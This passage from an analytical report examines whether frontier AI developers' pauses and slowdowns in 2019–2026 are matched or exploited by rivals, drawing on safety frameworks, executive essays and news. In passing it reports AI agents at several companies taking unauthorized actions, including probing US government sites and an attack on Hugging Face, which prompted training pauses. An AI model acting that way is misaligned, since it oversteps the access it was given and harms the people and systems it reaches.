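There was also little money at stake yet. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, but Boyer didn't co-found Genentech, the first major company to use it, until 1976. In 1977, a team at Boyer's university that was racing to clone the gene for insulin used a DNA carrier before NIH had certified it. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Using the uncertified carrier breached the later guidelines, not the pause, but it suggests that restraint became harder to maintain as the potential rewards grew.

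AI developers could copy how the pause began and ended. The leading researchers proposed it together, defined exactly what they would defer, and promised a meeting to decide what would replace the pause. Makers of advanced chips could also attach conditions to a scarce input, as Cohen did, but they would have to do so on a much larger scale and would risk losing sales.

AI developers can't pause while giving up as little as researchers in other fields did. A frontier developer that stops training may lose customers and investors as well as scientific credit. It also can't set aside just a narrow list of dangerous experiments, because the same training run can produce both profitable and dangerous abilities. Most importantly, a developer can benefit from breaking a pause without publishing anything, by using a secret model for its own research.

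## What AI developers have said they will do about rivals

Some AI developers have said in writing how their own safety precautions would depend on how careful their rivals are. They do this mainly in safety frameworks, which are voluntary policies that describe the dangers a company tests for and the safeguards it will adopt. These statements show what a company wants others to expect of it, which may differ from what it later does.

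### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to restrict its own training and deployment whether or not other developers did the same. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI, a research organization, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company would have had to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

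Anthropic replaced this policy on February 24, 2026. The version now in force, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains that the overall risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told Time it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor also reported that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

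The strength of this argument depends on whether only the race's winner can cause a disaster or any developer can. Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance of causing one and a careless developer has a 20% chance. If only the winner's system is dangerous and the careful developer is ahead, pausing and losing the race raises the risk from 5% to 20%. But if either developer can cause a disaster independently, the total risk is 24% while both continue and 20% if the careful one stops. Pausing would then increase the total risk only if the loss of the careful developer's safety research pushed the careless developer's risk above 24%.

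Anthropic changed the policy as its old promise was getting closer to a real test. On February 10, it reported that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, although it judged that its latest model had not. The timing shows how little a rival could have relied on the old promise, though not why Anthropic changed the policy.

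### Anthropic's clauses on competitors

Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has also made commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of these could require a delay, and both apply only to "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

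| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
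| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay |

The promise about a significant lead would limit how much ground a follower could gain. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead, stops completely, and regards any lead above three months as significant. A follower moving at Anthropic's former pace would close the gap to three months after three months, and one moving 50% faster would do so after two. Anthropic would restart with a three-month lead in both cases, so the faster follower would gain no extra ground during the delay, but Anthropic would have one month less for safety work. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, by contrast, the leader would let the follower catch up.

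This assumes that Anthropic can tell how far the follower has come. If it can't, it may lack the "clear evidence" that triggers the promise, so this uncertainty favors continuing. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

Anthropic's commitments don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, and they don't oblige it to match a rival's pause. Its promise to match careful competitors applies when they can show that their systems are safe, but a leader that pauses for safety usually does so because it can't yet show that. Anthropic has said it expects that it would slow down if others verifiably did, but this is not one of the commitments. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the commitments don't cover.

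### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI has written about the opposite case, in which a rival takes less care. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

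The reasoning behind OpenAI's clause is fairly strong for misuse. If a criminal can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, stricter safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because a second poorly controlled system adds its own chance of an accident. Only a release triggers the clause, so it would not apply to a rival that raced in secret. The clause also concerns safeguards, so it doesn't specify how fast OpenAI would go if another developer slowed down.

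### Amodei on slowing alone and together

The employees who said in July 2026 that no single developer could risk slowing alone were among the 1,134 signatories of an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They spoke for themselves, so a rival could infer that many employees would welcome a joint slowdown, but not that their companies would start one.

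Amodei borrowed the letter's name for his September essay and divided his plan by whose agreement each part required. Anthropic would unilaterally admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

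Amodei also said he had not favored a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, a slowdown is more valuable when models are closer to being dangerous, which is also when a follower has the most to gain from exploiting the slowdown.

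In his November essay, Amodei acknowledged a conflict in Anthropic's strategy. The company's example influences other companies more when it leads, but its lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even the best of those safer practices inadequate.

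In the November proposals, Amodei calls for a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve future models. Anthropic will meanwhile wait 14 days, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that 14-day waits would add at most 84 days of delay over six generations of models. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Häggström thinks that a company which might destroy the world should accept the longer delay unconditionally.

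Even 84 days is probably too high, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one multiplies it by 2.5, 14 days of work with the old model equals 11.2 days with the new one, so the company loses only 2.8 days. It would lose 18 days in a 90-day wait. The voluntary wait therefore barely slows the leader and gives a follower almost no chance to catch up.

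Amodei also wants the law to control the pace of frontier development more directly. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that he is open to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, but prefers to block training and deployment until the necessary safeguards exist. A federal center would decide when a pause was warranted. A cap on computing power would slow careful and careless developers alike, whereas requiring safeguards would reward safety work, because the developer that finished its safeguards first could proceed first. This would hold only if the center could tell good safeguards from bad ones.

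### Keeping ahead of authoritarian states

Concern about China has always limited Amodei's willingness to slow down. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic also argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid wasting their advantage in computing power.

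Amodei would protect the American lead both by continuing to advance and by holding China back. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the September essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad. In November, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, Amodei argued that the American lead was already large enough to allow reasonable precautions. A Chinese follower can therefore expect an American leader to slow down somewhat while also trying to keep it from catching up. The follower has little reason to slow down too, since that would preserve a gap that the leader wants to make permanent.

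In *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Betz (2026) reported on December 7 that Amodei would support a pause in frontier development if it was part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. This position is more consistent with his earlier claim that a pause is infeasible than with his claim that it is undesirable. The offer is also easy to make as long as nobody expects such a freeze.

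### OpenAI's proposed limit on intelligence

On November 30, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. They want to limit how capable AI becomes, whereas Amodei mainly wants to limit how fast its capabilities grow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman asked AI labs to agree on how smart superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase. Landymore (2026) quotes Altman in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* as saying that the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases" and as people's own abilities grow.

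Such a limit would work much like the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Followers could catch up to the leader, but they would have to stop at the limit too. Followers should prefer this to an equal slowdown for everyone, which would keep them behind. The leader would give up more than under an equal slowdown, because it would lose its lead if it had to wait long enough for followers to catch up.

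Developers would also need a common measure of how smart a model is, as *The Information* hints in the title *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem: How Smart Is Too Smart?*. OpenAI has one candidate, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026) reports that OpenAI's score fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he didn't know which abilities would appear at still lower scores, so a limit based on perplexity might come too late to prevent a dangerous ability. Publishing the scores would also show followers how far ahead the leader's unreleased models are.

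According to 凤凰网's account of the essay, OpenAI also complained that it increasingly had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs kept to the same standards, and that a pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Rivals could read this as a sign that OpenAI will be less willing to pause alone next time.

### What a follower can expect

The statements take effect under different conditions, so they give a follower very different grounds for predicting what a rival will do.

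| Takes effect | Statement | What a follower can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditionally | Anthropic admits embedded evaluators and waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research | Outside evidence about Anthropic's conduct, but hardly any time to catch up |
| Depending on rivals | Anthropic delays a highly capable model while it has a significant lead | A delay that ends when the follower gets close |
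| Depending on rivals | Anthropic matches competitors that can all show they are safe | Care in return for care, unless one competitor is careless |
| Depending on rivals | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Carelessness that spreads, within limits |
| Depending on rivals | OpenAI supports an agreed limit on intelligence | No restraint until the others agree |
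| Through law | Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait and training pauses | The same restraint on every developer the law covers |

Zuckerberg's view that each company should make its own technology safe fits none of these rows because it includes no promise about rivals.

The legal proposals would be a follower's best guide to a leader's future conduct, because a company can't withdraw from a law when it becomes inconvenient, but they have no effect until Congress passes one. Voluntary commitments apply immediately but are easy to change. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. On December 2, Anthropic still listed July's version as the latest, so it had not yet added the 14-day wait to the policy. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company is preparing policy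 proposals on the pace of AI development.

A stated wish to slow down is weaker still. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that Pachocki hoped for a slowdown, while OpenAI said its AI agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers did. Pachocki may well have been sincere, but his hope did not require OpenAI to slow down.

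A company can also be more cautious than its statements suggest. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, yet Amodei announced in November that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. He made any further delay depend on Anthropic's own progress in safety and security, not on what rivals did. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That promise does not depend on what competitors do, which is hard to reconcile with the company's argument that stopping alone could make the world less safe.

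## What rivals did when AI developers held back, 2019 to 2026

When AI developers slowed their training in 2026, they often told outsiders late, sometimes only after the slowdown was over, which made it harder for rivals to respond.

| Developer | What it held back | When | When outsiders learned | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The full version of GPT-2 | February to November 2019 | At once | Fear of misuse |
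| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | From April 2026 | At once | Dangerous capabilities |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in summer 2026 | August 18 | Securing research systems and extending monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold as of August 18, 2026 | August 18 | Better evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks in summer 2026 | Afterwards | Incidents involving agents |
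| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | September 25 to October 1, 2026 | Start: September 25. End: October 23 | Additional safeguards |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest | November 30 | Security and alignment |

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model practices tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Most of the training slowdowns followed incidents in which AI agents at several companies took unauthorized actions.

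### Two models kept from the public

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would misuse the full one. In August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own replication of the full model, three months before OpenAI released the original. Nvidia also announced a language model more than five times as large that August. Withholding GPT-2 therefore delayed others by about six months at most, and it did not deter a well-funded company from building a larger model.

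OpenAI responded in a more mixed way when Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without releasing it. The news site gentic.news reported that OpenAI planned to give vetted partners early access to powerful defensive tools, and took this as confirmation that Anthropic's cautious approach had become a template. But late that month OpenAI also released GPT-5.5, then its most powerful model. According to Newswav's *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI*, Altman now called the worry that had led OpenAI to restrict GPT-2 "misplaced", and said the company would learn by deploying its systems.

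Anthropic withheld Mythos, a finished model, but did not pause its research, so rivals had no pause to match or exploit. If gentic.news is right, OpenAI copied the way Anthropic released its most dangerous capabilities, but that doesn't mean OpenAI slowed down. GPT-5.5 isn't good evidence that OpenAI was trying to catch up either, since OpenAI had almost certainly started training it before hearing about Mythos.

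### OpenAI's slowdown in August

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. A critical model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

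On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning and a hold on its largest training run. A week later, Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety, but that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Some of these may have been safety experiments, but the high rate suggests that rivals had less opportunity to catch up than the word "pause" implied.

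OpenAI also expected others to reach the same point. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI" (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood that month to a caution flag in motor racing, under which drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. Siegler acknowledged that AI developers had no formal agreement to slow down. They also had nothing like the flag, which every driver can see and race officials enforce.

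Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. She argued that pacing means giving safety work enough time to meet a reasonable standard, not delaying by a fixed amount. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause OpenAI would have lost even more researchers. If he was right, the pause set OpenAI back by less than the lost training time, because it also helped the company keep researchers.

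Nolan reported that Anthropic also paused some training in private that summer, which its public position did not reflect. It may have been matching OpenAI if it stopped after August 18, but if it stopped earlier, the two companies were probably reacting separately to similar problems.

OpenAI was soon moving quickly again. On August 28, ten days after announcing the slowdown, it began training an internal model that it later called "significantly more capable" than Astra. OpenAI did not say whether this was the run it had put on hold, so either the hold ended within ten days of becoming public, or OpenAI started training another very capable model while its largest run waited. OpenAI also announced Astra as a product in early September, the day before Stratechery published *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

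### A rumor about a rival

The clearest example of pursuit in this period was OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, though OpenAI was responding to a rival's apparent progress, not to a slowdown. OpenAI began the work on September 1, two weeks after announcing that it was slowing down for safety. Altman later wrote that the company had heard rumors that Anthropic's models had solved a major mathematical problem: "We were curious if ours could do it too." Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the effort cost millions of dollars.

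OpenAI set its new model to work on every open Millennium Prize problem. When Navier–Stokes looked the most promising, OpenAI moved agents there from the other problems, and the successful group grew to about 10,000 agents working at once. When further training produced a better version of the model, the company switched the agents to it. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started.

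The rumor came from a private collaboration between Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI had found out about the pair's progress and adopted the same method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair published it, and that the proofs differ significantly.

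A developer that had just slowed down for safety could therefore still respond to a rumor about a rival within a day. OpenAI says it kept its usual strict safeguards throughout, so the effort isn't evidence that competition made it less careful. The effort also cost far less than training a frontier model. A company willing to spend millions of dollars to find out whether it can match a rival's proof may still hesitate to spend billions exploiting a rival's pause.

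### The weekend of September 12

The heads of three rival companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei's essay, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published the essay on Saturday, September 12, at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed at 7 p.m.

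Amodei's essay clearly prompted these statements, but it didn't necessarily change anyone's mind. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI was already calling for a slower race three days before the essay. Altman's most concrete step also came before it. In an interview given on September 11 and published the next day, he said OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Musk's support was more surprising, since he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

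None of the endorsements that Berkowitz quotes named a model, a date or a length of delay. Hassabis wrote that the details still needed "working through". David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

Both companies did announce changes to their training within three months. The evidence about other developers is much thinner, and a delay at any of them could easily have had other causes:

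- **Google DeepMind:** Hassabis gave his support in principle. Siegler had written in August that Google had fallen behind again, probably through some mixture of internal politics, lack of focus and attention to other kinds of AI. A late Google model would therefore not by itself show that the company was matching anyone.
- **SpaceXAI (formerly xAI):** Musk's endorsement shows that he changed his public position, but it contains no information about the company's training.
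- **Meta:** Zuckerberg had rejected a coordinated slowdown, so his company's delay of Muse is not evidence of matching.
- **DeepSeek and Moonshot:** Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having the same "we'd-better-stop moment". If either of these Chinese developers released a model late, a shortage of chips would be at least as likely an explanation as caution.

Because outsiders can't see a quiet postponement, the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that these companies continued at full speed.

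Some companies also held back for commercial reasons. Siegler noted that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon had said they were comfortable with others leading at the frontier. Both had invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, and could offer customers those companies' models without building the best ones themselves.

### A pause that ended in private

On September 25, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. It promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and expected to "hit pause" again as AI advanced (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Altman had endorsed Amodei's essay less than two weeks earlier, but the more obvious cause is the new incidents that came to light in between.

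Rivals had little reason to expect the US government to make them stop too. President Trump had just agreed with President Xi of China to share information on AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead of China.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but didn't disclose this until October 23 (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). For more than three weeks, a rival that relied on public statements would have thought OpenAI was still paused. If it had matched the apparent pause, it would have stopped for 28 days, while OpenAI stopped for about six. If it had rushed to catch up instead, it would have gained much less ground than it expected. A leader that announces when a pause begins but not when it ends therefore misleads its rivals and puts those that match the pause at a disadvantage.

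By early November, OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated critical for cybersecurity, according to a headline from Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). Rivals therefore saw a stronger product within weeks of the pause.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay in November is the closest case so far to a leading developer slowing down without an immediate crisis. Amodei said no incident had caused it and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

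*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work from the teams that train its models and run them efficiently. Yicai reported that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and that it would postpone training again if it hadn't met its standards by January.

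Amodei considers six weeks a long delay for this industry. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a follower kept up Anthropic's former pace while Anthropic stood still, six weeks would close nearly half of a three-month lead, but only 12% to 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months. The actual loss should be smaller, because Anthropic can still improve its existing models and use them for research.

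A shortage of money probably doesn't explain the delay, since Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, as Ortutay notes. A harder question, raised by a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, is whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and was moving on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such an obvious deception. That is some protection against a false claim, but it wouldn't help if the delay was sincere and Anthropic gave up very little by it.

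On December 1, Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone else would slow down. OpenAI called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in *People must remain in control of the future*, published within hours of Amodei's essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes OpenAI's proposals and its pause in September but mentions no new delay.

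OpenAI's essay may not have been a reply. It appeared on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, as Landymore points out, so OpenAI could have chosen the date before it knew of Anthropic's plans. Rivals also had very little time to react by early December. Developers plan large training runs months in advance, and a decision to postpone one or bring it forward might not show until well into 2027.

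### Why cause is hard to show

Two companies that slow down at about the same time may be reacting to the same events rather than to each other. By August 2026, Anthropic and Meta had both reported behavior similar to what OpenAI had found in its agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The article cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the attack on Hugging Face had started a broader shift in thinking across the industry. The companies also faced the same worried legislators, with elections approaching in November.

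Suppose an alarming incident occurs in one month out of four. Each developer has a 40% chance of slowing down in those months and a 5% chance in other months, regardless of what its rivals do. A follower would still slow down in about 30% of the months when the leader did, but in only 11% of the months when the leader didn't. The follower would seem to be matching the leader, although neither influenced the other.

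Government requests can also make one company's delay look like a response to another's. Axios reported that in August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both going through a voluntary federal review of their models, and that the government hadn't published the details. If officials privately asked both companies to delay a release, outsiders might think the second company was following the first.

Rivals' slower progress may also have made Anthropic's slowdown possible. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic had become less worried about being overtaken, because OpenAI had already lost about as much time to safety problems that autumn and Chinese developers were starting to fall behind. It is uncertain whether OpenAI lost as much time as Anthropic. OpenAI's two announced pauses add up to about 20 days, less than half of Anthropic's six weeks, but it may have lost more time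 to the hold on its largest run.

It isn't clear which company was the leader, because OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models and, by Amodei's estimate, only a few months separated the American developers. If OpenAI led in August and Anthropic in November, each company was the leader during one slowdown and a follower during the other. If Anthropic led throughout, OpenAI's August slowdown was a follower's decision to fall further behind, which most of the race models don't predict.

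Secrecy about schedules makes delays harder to measure, because outsiders need to know when training would otherwise have started and developers rarely publish such plans. Anthropic revealed its original November start date only on the last day of that month. A rival that had also planned a November run could have moved it to January, left it alone or already finished it, and outsiders could not have told which.

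The leaders also kept selling and releasing models. OpenAI released Astra and GPT-6 Cyber within three months of announcing its August slowdown, and Anthropic's delay didn't affect the models it already offered. A follower that judged its rivals by their products would have seen little sign of a slowdown. If it then sped up, it might have been responding to the new models rather than to the slowdown.

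Finally, there are very few cases. The training slowdowns of 2026 all happened at two companies within about half a year, and some overlapped. Krieger compared more than 10,000 drug projects and still had to separate the effect of a competitor's failure from everything else that might end a trial.

Anthropic's delay may eventually provide a better test, because it is longer than OpenAI's announced pauses and no particular incident caused it. The most useful evidence would be a rival's training schedule that an outside evaluator recorded before November 30. If the rival later postponed a run without an incident, a government request or a technical problem of its own, that would be fairly strong evidence of matching, while moving the run forward would suggest pursuit.
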